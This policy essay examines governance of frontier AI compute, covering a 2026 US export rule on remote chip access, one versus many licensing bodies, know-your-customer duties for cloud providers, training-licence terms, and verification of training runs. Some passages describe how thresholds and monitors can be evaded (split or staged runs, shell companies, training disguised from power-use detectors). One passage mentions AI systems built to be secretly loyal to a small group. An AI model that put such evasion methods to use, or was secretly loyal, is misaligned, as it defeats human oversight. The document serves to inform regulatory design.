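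The trigger applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the trigger by dividing 2,000 chips among three buildings joined by fast cables. The provision suits training particularly well because chips working on the same model must exchange data constantly. It is less effective when a customer runs separate experiments in unconnected data centres with 700 chips each.

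How to count several customers in one building is less clear. Suppose three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well under the trigger, but together they have 14.2 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the three together. Katten describes it as compute for "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. A cautious operator would add the three together.

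The trigger also measures the chips' capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses them. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, and its supplier would need a licence. A company that rented 750 for a year would stay just below the trigger and perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴, or 27 times as many. The bureau wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training. A capacity limit suits the first purpose, but it's quite a crude way to limit the size of a training run.

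One use is exempt from the licence requirement. A data centre may provide any amount of compute for a *commercial recommender system*, the software a shop or social network uses to choose what to show its users, as long as the supplier reports the details to the bureau. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate new text, images or code. Enforcing this exemption requires someone to check that the machines aren't also training a language model. Katten also found that the document's introduction contradicts the regulation by implying that operators who serve recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

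### More countries and more exceptions

The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence whatever their intended use. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk there of *diversion*, the movement of chips to users it hasn't approved. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45 countries. The Secretary of Commerce may add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

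Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need this country licence, though their suppliers must report the shipments every month. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can therefore receive chips without a licence while a Malaysian competitor waits for one. The control on rented compute still applies to American operators abroad. American companies may also lose their advantage in receiving chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent remarks by the president about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, although it's unclear what policy might follow.

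The United Arab Emirates gets better terms than the five added countries. Most shipments there need a licence, but the bureau's default is to grant one, and shipments solely for companies on an approved list need none. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Emirates were in the middle group, with a national cap. A government export gate can easily become a tool of diplomacy, and a country's treatment may depend as much on its relations with Washington as on the risk that its chips will be diverted.

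### Whether the law covers rented compute

The bureau's authority is much firmer over hardware than over rented computing time. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that its regulations didn't cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. Congress hasn't passed the bill, but the bureau now treats a change in a data centre's customers as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if nobody moves them.

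A court might accept this, since the bureau has long regulated how buyers use controlled goods. If a court rejected it, suppliers would presumably still need a licence when they knew that a data centre would serve restricted companies. But the data centre could then buy its chips first and look for Chinese tenants later, so much of the rule would be ineffective.

Applicants deal with one licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, but it may not be the office that decides. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing and direction of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) WilmerHale takes the unusual wording of that attribution as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to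 issue the rule.

### A second gate in Beijing

The Chinese government controls what its companies import, so American permission alone doesn't get a chip into China. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025. In January 2026 they reportedly held up imports of the H200, then approved some for selected companies.

Chips must pass both gates, so the smaller allowance decides how many reach China. If Washington would permit 500,000 and Beijing 200,000, Chinese companies get 200,000, and raising the American limit would not increase that number. The American government would also collect its 25% only on those 200,000. Washington restricts chips because it worries about what Chinese developers and the Chinese military might do with them, while Beijing wants to avoid dependence on a rival and leave room for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. When Beijing turns chips away,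 American officials can't take the low sales as proof that their own controls work.

Renting chips abroad avoids Beijing's import gate because the chips never enter China. The November rule puts an American gate on that route, and host countries may add their own. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

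The bureau has also tried to influence the use of Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, because the chips might contain controlled American technology. The warning may deter European banks, but it is unlikely to stop developers in Shenzhen.

### Rules that keep changing

Companies' easiest complaint about this gate is that they can't plan for its rules. A data centre takes years to build and pay for, and the rules have changed several times within that period. The table shows how the rules have changed for a Malaysian operator that wants to buy advanced chips and rent some of them to a Chinese company.

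| Date | Buying chips for Malaysia | Renting them to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No licence for Malaysia as a destination | No exports "for an entity" from China, with no express mention of renting |
| January 2025 | National cap or validated status, with compliance due in May | Same uncertainty |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the cap | A warning sign of possible military use if the customer trains models |
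| March 2026 | Draft conditions by size, later withdrawn | Same uncertainty |
| November 2026 | Licence, unless the operator has an American parent | Licence above 12 million TPP |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's May guidance (2026) showed how hard it was to tell which rules applied. The bureau was still declining to enforce the Diffusion Rule's licence requirements for most destinations. But it reminded exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a licence anywhere in the world, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

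In November the bureau went further and asserted that some rentals had needed a licence all along. National Law Review mocks this as a ban on renting compute to China, retroactive to 2023. WilmerHale's account suggests a narrower claim. The older requirement covers chips for a data centre where a restricted company is the purchaser or uses more than half of the total compute.

If a Malaysian data centre with 2,000 H100s rented 900 of them to a Chinese company, it would be above the new trigger, at 14.2 million TPP, but below half of its capacity, so only the new rule would apply. If it rented out 1,100, more than half, the bureau could say that the chips had needed a licence from the start. The bureau wants companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Katten advises talking to a lawyer before reporting.

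Some of the rule changes can be defended as responses to changing technology. A fixed limit on chip performance soon becomes either too strict or too loose, and renting became a problem only after controls on buying started to have an effect. But the change of president better explains why the government announced a worldwide system of caps, dropped it four months later and then took eighteen months to replace it. A compute authority with fixed terms for its directors and a duty to give notice might be steadier, though it would also be slower to close a loophole.

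The November rule took effect on 19 November, before the bureau had heard public comments. On 1 December, Holland & Knight and Jones Day both still described it as in force. Data centres that already provide restricted companies with more than the trigger amount have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, so an operator has to apply without knowing whether the bureau will revise the rule. Legal 500 lists other open questions, including what the bureau will weigh in a case-by-case review and what happens if the 90 days run out before a licence arrives.

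## The case for many licensed providers instead of one

A buyer refused by the Bureau of Industry and Security has no other office to apply to, and the same would be true under any of the exclusive authorities proposed for AI. An alternative is to license many cloud companies to rent out large amounts of compute, on condition that they check their customers, keep records and cut off anyone who breaks published rules. The government would write the rules and punish providers that ignored them, but no single office would decide on every training run.

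### Power that is hard to take back

Whoever controls all frontier compute can choose which companies build the most capable AI and can pressure anyone who depends on it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this danger against the benefits of centralising by comparing a single Western project with several competing ones. It is a rough research note from the group that later drew up the Intelsat-style plan.

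A single project would end racing between Western companies, but regulation could also restrain the race. Competition sometimes helps safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict, since pooling the West's compute might lengthen the American lead or prompt China to pool its own. A government that had centralised AI to beat China would also find it awkward to stop halfway.

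The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, so its model weights would be harder to steal, but they would also be more valuable to thieves. Forethought therefore expects centralising to help more against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have an even stronger motive to try.

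Forethought is more confident that power would become concentrated. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it could keep its best models to itself because nobody else would be selling better ones. A small group could more easily build AI systems that were secretly loyal to them and use those systems to seize power. Companies with competitors have to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly would share access only while someone forced it to. A charter could require the project to share access and stay out of politics, but Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its charter.

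The Forethought paper's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", with a lot of uncertainty. This conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledges that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of the paper's reasoning about power and still prefer one project.

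A compute authority might not build AI, so applying this argument to one is an inference. It applies best to a sole operator, or to MAGIC, which would have both the machines and the models. A permit office would have no models to misuse, but it could speed up its friends' applications and delay those of their rivals. A president who controlled it could threaten to refuse any developer a permit. Forethought is less worried about permits than about a single developer. One of the good outcomes it describes has many projects, with a central body approving the training of significantly more capable AI.

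### Mistakes without a comparison

Having five regulators in the earlier example made it easier for a dangerous run to get through, but it also makes a safe run less likely to be blocked. Suppose that each regulator wrongly refuses a safe run 10% of the time, again independently. A single regulator would block one safe run in ten. With five, a safe run is blocked only if all of them refuse it, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a bad run could kill millions of people, wrongful approvals matter far more than wrongful refusals, and one strict body is the better choice. Having several is better if the worst that a bad run can do is waste money.

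A single regulator also has trouble learning from its refusals. A blocked run produces no model, so nobody finds out whether the model would have been dangerous. If two regulators use different tests and one regularly approves what the other refuses, outsiders can at least see how the approved models turned out. Similarly, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that because even leading experts disagree deeply about how AI will progress, the only way to find out who is right about innovation is to let many companies make big bets, most of which will fail. Trial and error works well for learning which designs sell, but it is a terrible way to learn which ones cause catastrophes, because the catastrophes have to happen first.

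If one organisation ran all the frontier data centres, a failure of its shared systems could stop every frontier training run at once. Sitaraman and Narechania point out in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a cyberattack, a storm or one employee's mistake at a large cloud provider could shut down dozens of AI applications for hours or days.

### Whether a central office could keep up

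Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator would be quick or well informed enough. Regulating AI will probably require using AI, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. They may also lack money even when politicians support their work. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose export controls on chips often had support from both parties in Congress. Yet in early 2025 the bureau had outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut.

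Rules can also go out of date while an agency is still learning to enforce them. Many proposed thresholds used a model's size or initial training as a measure of its capability. Then OpenAI and others produced "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training on hard problems. Ball argues that many existing thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

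Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that joined and met its chosen body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and the government would supervise them. Ball sees ordinary regulation as a monopoly and asks why people who value competition elsewhere take that monopoly for granted.

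The complaint about money describes Congress convincingly, but a new law could fund an authority from licence fees. Hiring may be less of a problem than critics assume, since Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able people. The private scheme has a more serious weakness, because a reckless developer could stay out and take its chances in court, and a body that competes for developers has a reason to go easy on them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to overcome the bodies' interest in attracting members.

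Ball also mentions a possible "Compute Reserve", which would adjust the amount of compute on the world market much as a central bank manages money. He doesn't develop the idea, and he sees no sense in limiting compute for the domestic economy.

### What governments are likely to accept

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. It expects a *regime complex*, a set of institutions with overlapping tasks and different members. These institutions would share scientific knowledge, set common standards, spread the benefits of AI and protect collective security.

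The paper traces this partly to old disagreements about how to govern the internet. The United States has mostly left the internet to companies, the European Union regulates it to protect people's rights, and the Chinese state controls it directly. Governments that disagree about this are unlikely to give one body the power to decide who trains advanced AI.

This is a forecast about politics and is little help in judging which arrangement would be safest. It has held up quite well so far, since the calls in 2026 for an international AI body would leave decisions about compute with national governments. A regime complex could still include one body with exclusive control over the largest training runs if the great powers wanted it, but the Carnegie Endowment gives reasons to think they won't want it soon.

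### How a cloud provider would check its customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are before they move large sums for them, under what the industry calls *know-your-customer* rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would put a similar duty on companies that rent out compute:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, starting at about the amount that developers used for models such as GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
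2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and converts them into FLOP. It sets itself warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its *beneficial owners*, the people who control it or own at least 25%. It also asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any.
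4. The provider reports customers who fit a high-risk profile. Signs include unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. If the customer hasn't passed the checks when it reaches the threshold, the provider cuts off access. The government can also order a provider to stop serving a customer who breaks the rules.

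At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. A customer with 50,000 chips would set off the warnings after about 29 and 47 days and reach the threshold after 59. If the provider assumed every chip was running at full speed, the customer would seem to reach it after only 23 days. The count also includes experiments and failed attempts, which Egan and Heim suggest can bring the total to between two and four times the compute of the training run. The count is a good way to find customers who deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure any particular run.

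The checks should be cheap because so few customers would need them. Egan and Heim expected the scheme to cover only a handful of models at first, mostly at companies that could easily afford the paperwork. Rules that applied more widely could cost much more, as they do in banking. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As *securers*, they protect model weights and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they can show investigators afterwards who used a large cluster. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and whether their jobs match what they reported. As *enforcers*, they refuse compute to developers without a required licence. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and turn some passengers away.

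The comparison with airlines also shows that these checks don't determine how many licensing bodies there should be. An airline can check a passport without deciding who deserves one. Cloud providers could likewise enforce the decisions of one compute authority, of several private regulators or of a government that has published a list of conditions. The providers act as separate gatekeepers only if they can exercise some judgement of their own.

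The United States began to set up a limited version under Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but the government has since rescinded it. The November 2026 export rule brings back part of the idea but would give the government little information about an American developer's training run.

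### Keeping the gatekeepers neutral

Many cloud providers have a stake in the companies they would be checking. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google rents out compute while training its own models. A provider could use a safety check to delay a competitor, or approve its own project with little scrutiny.

Sitaraman and Narechania would borrow remedies from the law on railways, telephones and electricity. One is *structural separation*, which bars a company from combining certain businesses, such as running a cloud and developing the models that depend on it. The rule is fairly easy to enforce because the regulator needs to know only what the company owns. But it would be very disruptive, because Google would have to split in two, and a developer like Meta might have to give up its own data centres.

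A milder remedy is a duty of *non-discrimination*. The provider could keep both businesses but would have to serve every customer on equal terms and at public, uniform prices. Without the pricing rule, it could shut out a rival by quoting an absurdly high price. However, discrimination is harder to prove than ownership, especially when compute is scarce and some customers have to wait.

A duty to serve everyone seems to conflict with a duty to turn away dangerous customers. One solution is to let providers refuse customers only on published grounds, with a right of appeal. This would make refusals fairer, but would remove much of the independent judgement that makes several gatekeepers better than one.

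Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest a government-run cloud alongside the private ones, and rules that make it easier to move between providers. Without such measures there may not be many providers to license, since three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate cloud computing. Strict licence conditions could concentrate the market further by favouring large providers with compliance departments, although Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the duties would fall only on the very largest operations. The legal tradition does not always favour competition either, since legislators have also used licences to keep new firms out, for instance when duplicate railways would have wasted money.

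### One customer, several clouds

Supporters of a single authority have two good replies to these arguments. A provider that refuses a customer loses the sale to a less careful competitor. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the provider would earn about $140 million from the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example. It may face a fine for accepting a customer it should have refused, but only if someone finds out.

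According to Egan and Heim, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. This suggests that competing gatekeepers will follow the rules if a regulator is willing to punish them, so a system with many providers still needs a strong central enforcer.

The other reply is that a customer can split a large run among providers. American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people began splitting them into smaller ones, a practice known as *structuring*. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer who divided a run of that size equally among three providers would reach only 33% of the threshold at each, below even the first warning.

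Running the pieces in three places at once would need very fast links. Egan and Heim add that developers prefer one large cluster and usually have to negotiate for it with a sales team, who would notice an order of that size. But a developer could use the providers one after another, training for 20 days at the first, then copying the unfinished model to the second and continuing there. This would not need a fast connection between them. Rules that made it easier for honest customers to change providers would also make this easier.

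Pooled reporting would deal with the simplest version of the trick. If providers compared customer lists and added up each customer's use, they would see that the three thirds made one complete run. A technique called *private set intersection* lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. American antitrust law may restrict this kind of cooperation between competitors, but regulators have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim would seek similar guidance for sharing information about compute use, or protection in a new law.

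A pool can't connect customers who have hidden their connection, so three shell companies with three different front men as owners would keep separate totals. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% rule, and the provider would then have to work out who really controls the company. The pool would also miss providers in countries that hadn't joined, and developers' own data centres unless the law covered them. It would count only operations, so it wouldn't show whether the resulting model was safe.

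Pooling records also brings back some of the centralization its supporters wanted to avoid, because somebody has to combine the records and decide what to do when a total exceeds the threshold. A shared register with no power to stop a training run is much less dangerous than a compute authority, but it would make such an authority easier to set up.

### Whether AI tends toward monopoly anyway

Spreading control among many companies won't last if the economics of AI drive most of them out of the market. Sitaraman and Narechania state that machine learning has the characteristics of a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so a second company has to pay for training again. The company with the most users may also collect the most data, improve its model and attract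 still more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training is small compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to run it and over $10 billion in revenue. One company would then spend $6 billion to serve the market, and two with equally expensive models would spend $7 billion between them. Four would spend $9 billion, which is still less than the revenue, assuming competition didn't push prices down.

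The example still fits the textbook definition, since one company remains the cheapest option, but it shows that duplication may be affordable. It also leaves out research costs, which a developer must keep paying to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money and attribute this to investment in research and growth.

Their better argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on its later and better V3, a figure that excludes earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, so a follower who waits two years pays an eighth as much. They also think that user data matters less now that developers improve models by setting them problems with answers that a computer can check.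 And customers may keep paying for several models because each is better at some tasks.

On present evidence, Goldstein and Salib have the stronger case about models, where several companies have held the lead in the last few years. They agree that chips and cloud computing are more concentrated and leave open what will happen in those markets, which matter most to a system of licensed compute providers. Their argument also does not answer the safety case for a single authority. They are sympathetic to slowing AI down to reduce the risk of extinction, but treat that as a separate question from market power. If companies can follow the leaders cheaply, that would be another reason to keep lowering the threshold, whoever controls access to compute.

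## What a training licence would have to specify

However many licensing bodies a country has, a good training licence would let officials refuse a dangerous run without letting them reward a friend or punish a rival. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has published short proposals for Britain and the United States that are specific enough to criticise.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check their customers. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically if they added no significant capabilities. A developer that broke the regulator's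 prohibitions could lose its licences and its models, and might face prosecution.

The drafts are only a few pages long, so gaps are to be expected. They set no deadline for decisions, include no rule for counting a company's sites together, and don't cover transfers or appeals. The American version also has a drafting error in the clause that bars developers from building certain systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". Read literally, the clause permits only those of the systems that nobody can show to be safe. The British version words this correctly. ControlAI's intent is clear, but a company with a billion-dollar run at stake would have its lawyers argue for the literal reading.

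### What triggers the requirement

A licence requirement could depend on the FLOP of a planned training run, the capacity of a cluster, or the total compute a customer has used. Unless the rules specify which measure applies, developers can't tell whether they need a licence, and officials can decide after the fact.

ControlAI bases its licensing thresholds on the size of the training run for developers and on computing capacity for data centres. The data-centre threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100 H100s at peak speed, which would be worth roughly $3 million at the chip price used for MIRI's cluster limit. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that. At 40% utilisation, 100 chips would need nearly eight years to reach the training-licence threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so most holders of a compute licence could never carry out a run that needs a training licence.

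A low compute threshold is sensible for a register of who has chips, but a bad idea for discretionary permission, because each extra applicant gives the licensing body another chance to grant or withhold a favour. The rules could therefore require organisations to report based on their computing capacity, and to seek permission based on the size of a training run. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly treats a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold.

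A developer can start from another company's finished model or train on its answers, and a count of new operations would miss the compute that went into that model. The essay Keep the Future Human defines training compute to include the computation behind earlier models and data, traced back until a person has significantly changed the input. This closes the loophole but also covers a student who spends a trivial amount of compute adjusting a downloaded model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The definition would need an exemption for small additions and a rule to stop people from using the exemption repeatedly.

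A training licence would also have to specify how compute is added up. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could train a model for 9 × 10²⁴, stop, and continue from the same weights twice more, each time using the same amount. The model would have used 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any single run needing a licence. A company could likewise stay below ControlAI's capacity trigger by spreading its chips over many small buildings, since the drafts have no equivalent of the provision for linked data centres in the US export rule of November 2026. Shell companies can also hide common ownership, as the last section described, and a better definition of "affiliate" won't fully solve that. Counting compute by model as well as by company may help, so that whoever continues training a set of weights inherits its total.

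### What an applicant has to show

Belfield suggests that developers submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do. The safety case would probably include evidence about expected capabilities, details of information security and plans for testing. ControlAI asks for plans to reduce risk, including procedures for shutting the system down.

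A licence needs a test for refusal as well as a list of required documents. If it doesn't state what evidence is good enough, two similar developers can get different answers, and neither can prove that it was treated unfairly. Favouritism is easiest to hide in this part of the licence, which is also the hardest part to write. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that several of the main provisions in a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 rely on the term "severe risk" without defining it. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Under the framework, the government would work out methods together with the companies it measures.

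A licence condition might be the wrong one even if it is perfectly measurable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't establish that the limit makes anyone safer.

The authority could use the same application form for every company, refuse licences only on published grounds, and publish its reasons with trade secrets removed. Outsiders could then compare its decisions and notice if one company kept getting easier treatment, though the authority might still make the wrong decision about a dangerous model.

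### What a 90-day wait costs

Without a deadline, an official can refuse an application by never answering it, even if the developer has already rented 100,000 H100s for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

1. Working speed, taking an H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
2. Length of the run: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.
3. Chip-hours for the run: 100,000 × 24 × 145 ≈ 347 million.
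4. Chip-hours lost in a 90-day wait: 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million.

The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price the wait costs $972 million. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (iXBT, 2026) reports Silicon Data figures that put the rate closer to $3 in August, which would lower the cost to about $650 million. At either price, the wait adds 62% to the chip cost of the run.

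These are upper estimates. A customer renting 100,000 chips would negotiate a better price, and could use the chips for other work while it waited, such as running existing models or experiments below the threshold. It could also apply before its rental began. But developers can't always plan around an unknown date, and rents may rise while they wait. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to Ornn Data figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

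A large company can survive a loss of this size more easily than a new one, so an authority that is equally slow with every applicant still favours the incumbents. An official who wants to help one developer can do so just by answering its application first.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the authority misses it. In OpenAI's framework, which covers the release of models rather than their training, a developer can go ahead if the government's evaluator hasn't finished in time, and the evaluator has no power to block a release even if it has. Khan concludes that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. Developers gain by submitting enormous applications late if a missed deadline means approval, but the authority has little reason to hurry if it means refusal. ControlAI suggests funding its proposed American regulator through fees, partly so that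 it decides promptly.

Changing the questions on the form can be slow too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes two approval steps of 60 days each before an American agency can put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. It calls this delay unacceptable for such a fast-moving technology and argues that Congress should make exceptions. But Khan values public consultation because an agency that can rewrite binding rules at will is more open to pressure from the companies that know most about the technology. An exception for technical questions, with a consultation afterwards, might keep most of the benefits of both speed and consultation.

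### Approval in stages

Before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so an authority that decides only at the start has to approve or refuse the whole run on a forecast. Belfield expects regulation to develop gradually, from notice of a run, to risk assessments, to advance approval. The authority could also approve a single run in stages.

One option is the metered licence that Keep the Future Human describes, which lets the developer use a set amount of compute before it needs fresh permission. The run in the example could have five instalments of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 29 days. If the chips stood idle for three days at each of the four reviews, the developer would lose about 29 million chip-hours, worth $86 million to $130 million. Letting the next instalment start while the authority examined the last saved copy of the model would avoid most of this loss.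 The authority would then always be examining a slightly older model than the one in training, which is tolerable if abilities improve smoothly but dangerous if they jump.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such permissions into hardware. The chips would not start a very large run without a cryptographic licence, which could expire after a set time. The paper distinguishes fixed rules, which apply to every device, from licences, which an authority can withhold from a particular company. Fixed rules are harder to use to favour particular companies, so as much of the licence as possible should consist of them, for example a requirement that every developer run the same tests after each instalment.

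*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system for approvals that need several parties' signatures, and it leaves open what happens if a party doesn't respond. If the machines stop when a signature is missing, any signatory could halt a run by not responding.

### Checking that the run matches the licence

A licence that nobody can check mostly restrains honest developers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme for checking training runs, and much of the later work builds on it:

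1. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, detailed enough to show how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that each snapshot fits a declared run.
4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster that inspectors don't know about.

Sampling works because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips and each held a usable snapshot, inspecting 300 chips at random would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 300 that the Acheson–Lilienthal report expected a single diffusion plant to need. But the scheme needs chips that record snapshots securely and a reliable way to check a transcript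 without repeating the whole run. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated transcript checks as needing research and development.

Researchers have since moved toward devices outside the chip, which could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's network traffic for later checking. The proposal does not cover finding undeclared clusters.

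In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to graphics processors while they idled, trained models or ran them for users. A detector that had learned only the permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated training with permitted work, and typically did so within three seconds.

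The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to estimate the rate well. At that rate, 100,000 separate sensors would give inspectors over 11,000 false alarms an hour. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording what permitted work looks like, the detector can learn to treat training as normal, without any sign that something is wrong.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's power use. Its method catches most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise it found still escapes detection about one time in seven after a day, but needs 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The extra compute is a deterrent for a company with a budget, though perhaps less of one for a government.

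These methods suit a site that has promised to do no training. At a site with a training licence, inspectors would expect to see training and would need to know how much there was and of which model, which still requires something like Shavit's transcripts. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until research advances, and consider interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work the most readily available methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates of how long verification built into hardware will take, ranging from two years to never. A licence issued today would have to rely mainly on billing records and employees willing to report their employer.

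### Transfer, suspension and appeal

If developers can sell their licences, a company the authority refused can buy one from a company it approved. But a total ban on transfers would be clumsy, because even an ordinary merger could stop a training run. The licence could name the developer, the model and the site, and require a new ownership check if control of the developer changes. It should also cover partially trained weights, since a buyer could otherwise finish the run elsewhere.

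The power to suspend a licence is necessary because a model may turn out to be dangerous after approval, but an official can also use it to threaten a company. ControlAI's more recent proposal for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, replaces licences with a ban on developing superintelligence and requires designated compute suppliers to keep registers of their customers. A minister could issue a suspension notice to anyone believed likely to break the law, if continuing the activity risked contributing to superintelligence. The notice must give its grounds and an end date, but the bill doesn't limit how long a suspension can last.

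The bill's emergency directions have better limits, although a minister could issue one to a company that had broken no rule. A direction lasts at most six months, and the minister has to consider less restrictive measures. To renew it, the minister must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. These limits matter because idling the 100,000 chips in the example for six months would lose about 440 million chip-hours. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

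The bill has no special appeal procedure for either measure. A company with nowhere to appeal will lobby the minister instead, which leads to commercial favours. Appeals must be quick, preferably decided within weeks by people who understand the technology. The training run should normally stay paused during the appeal, because a court can compensate a company for lost time but can't undo a catastrophe.

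### How the opium agencies did

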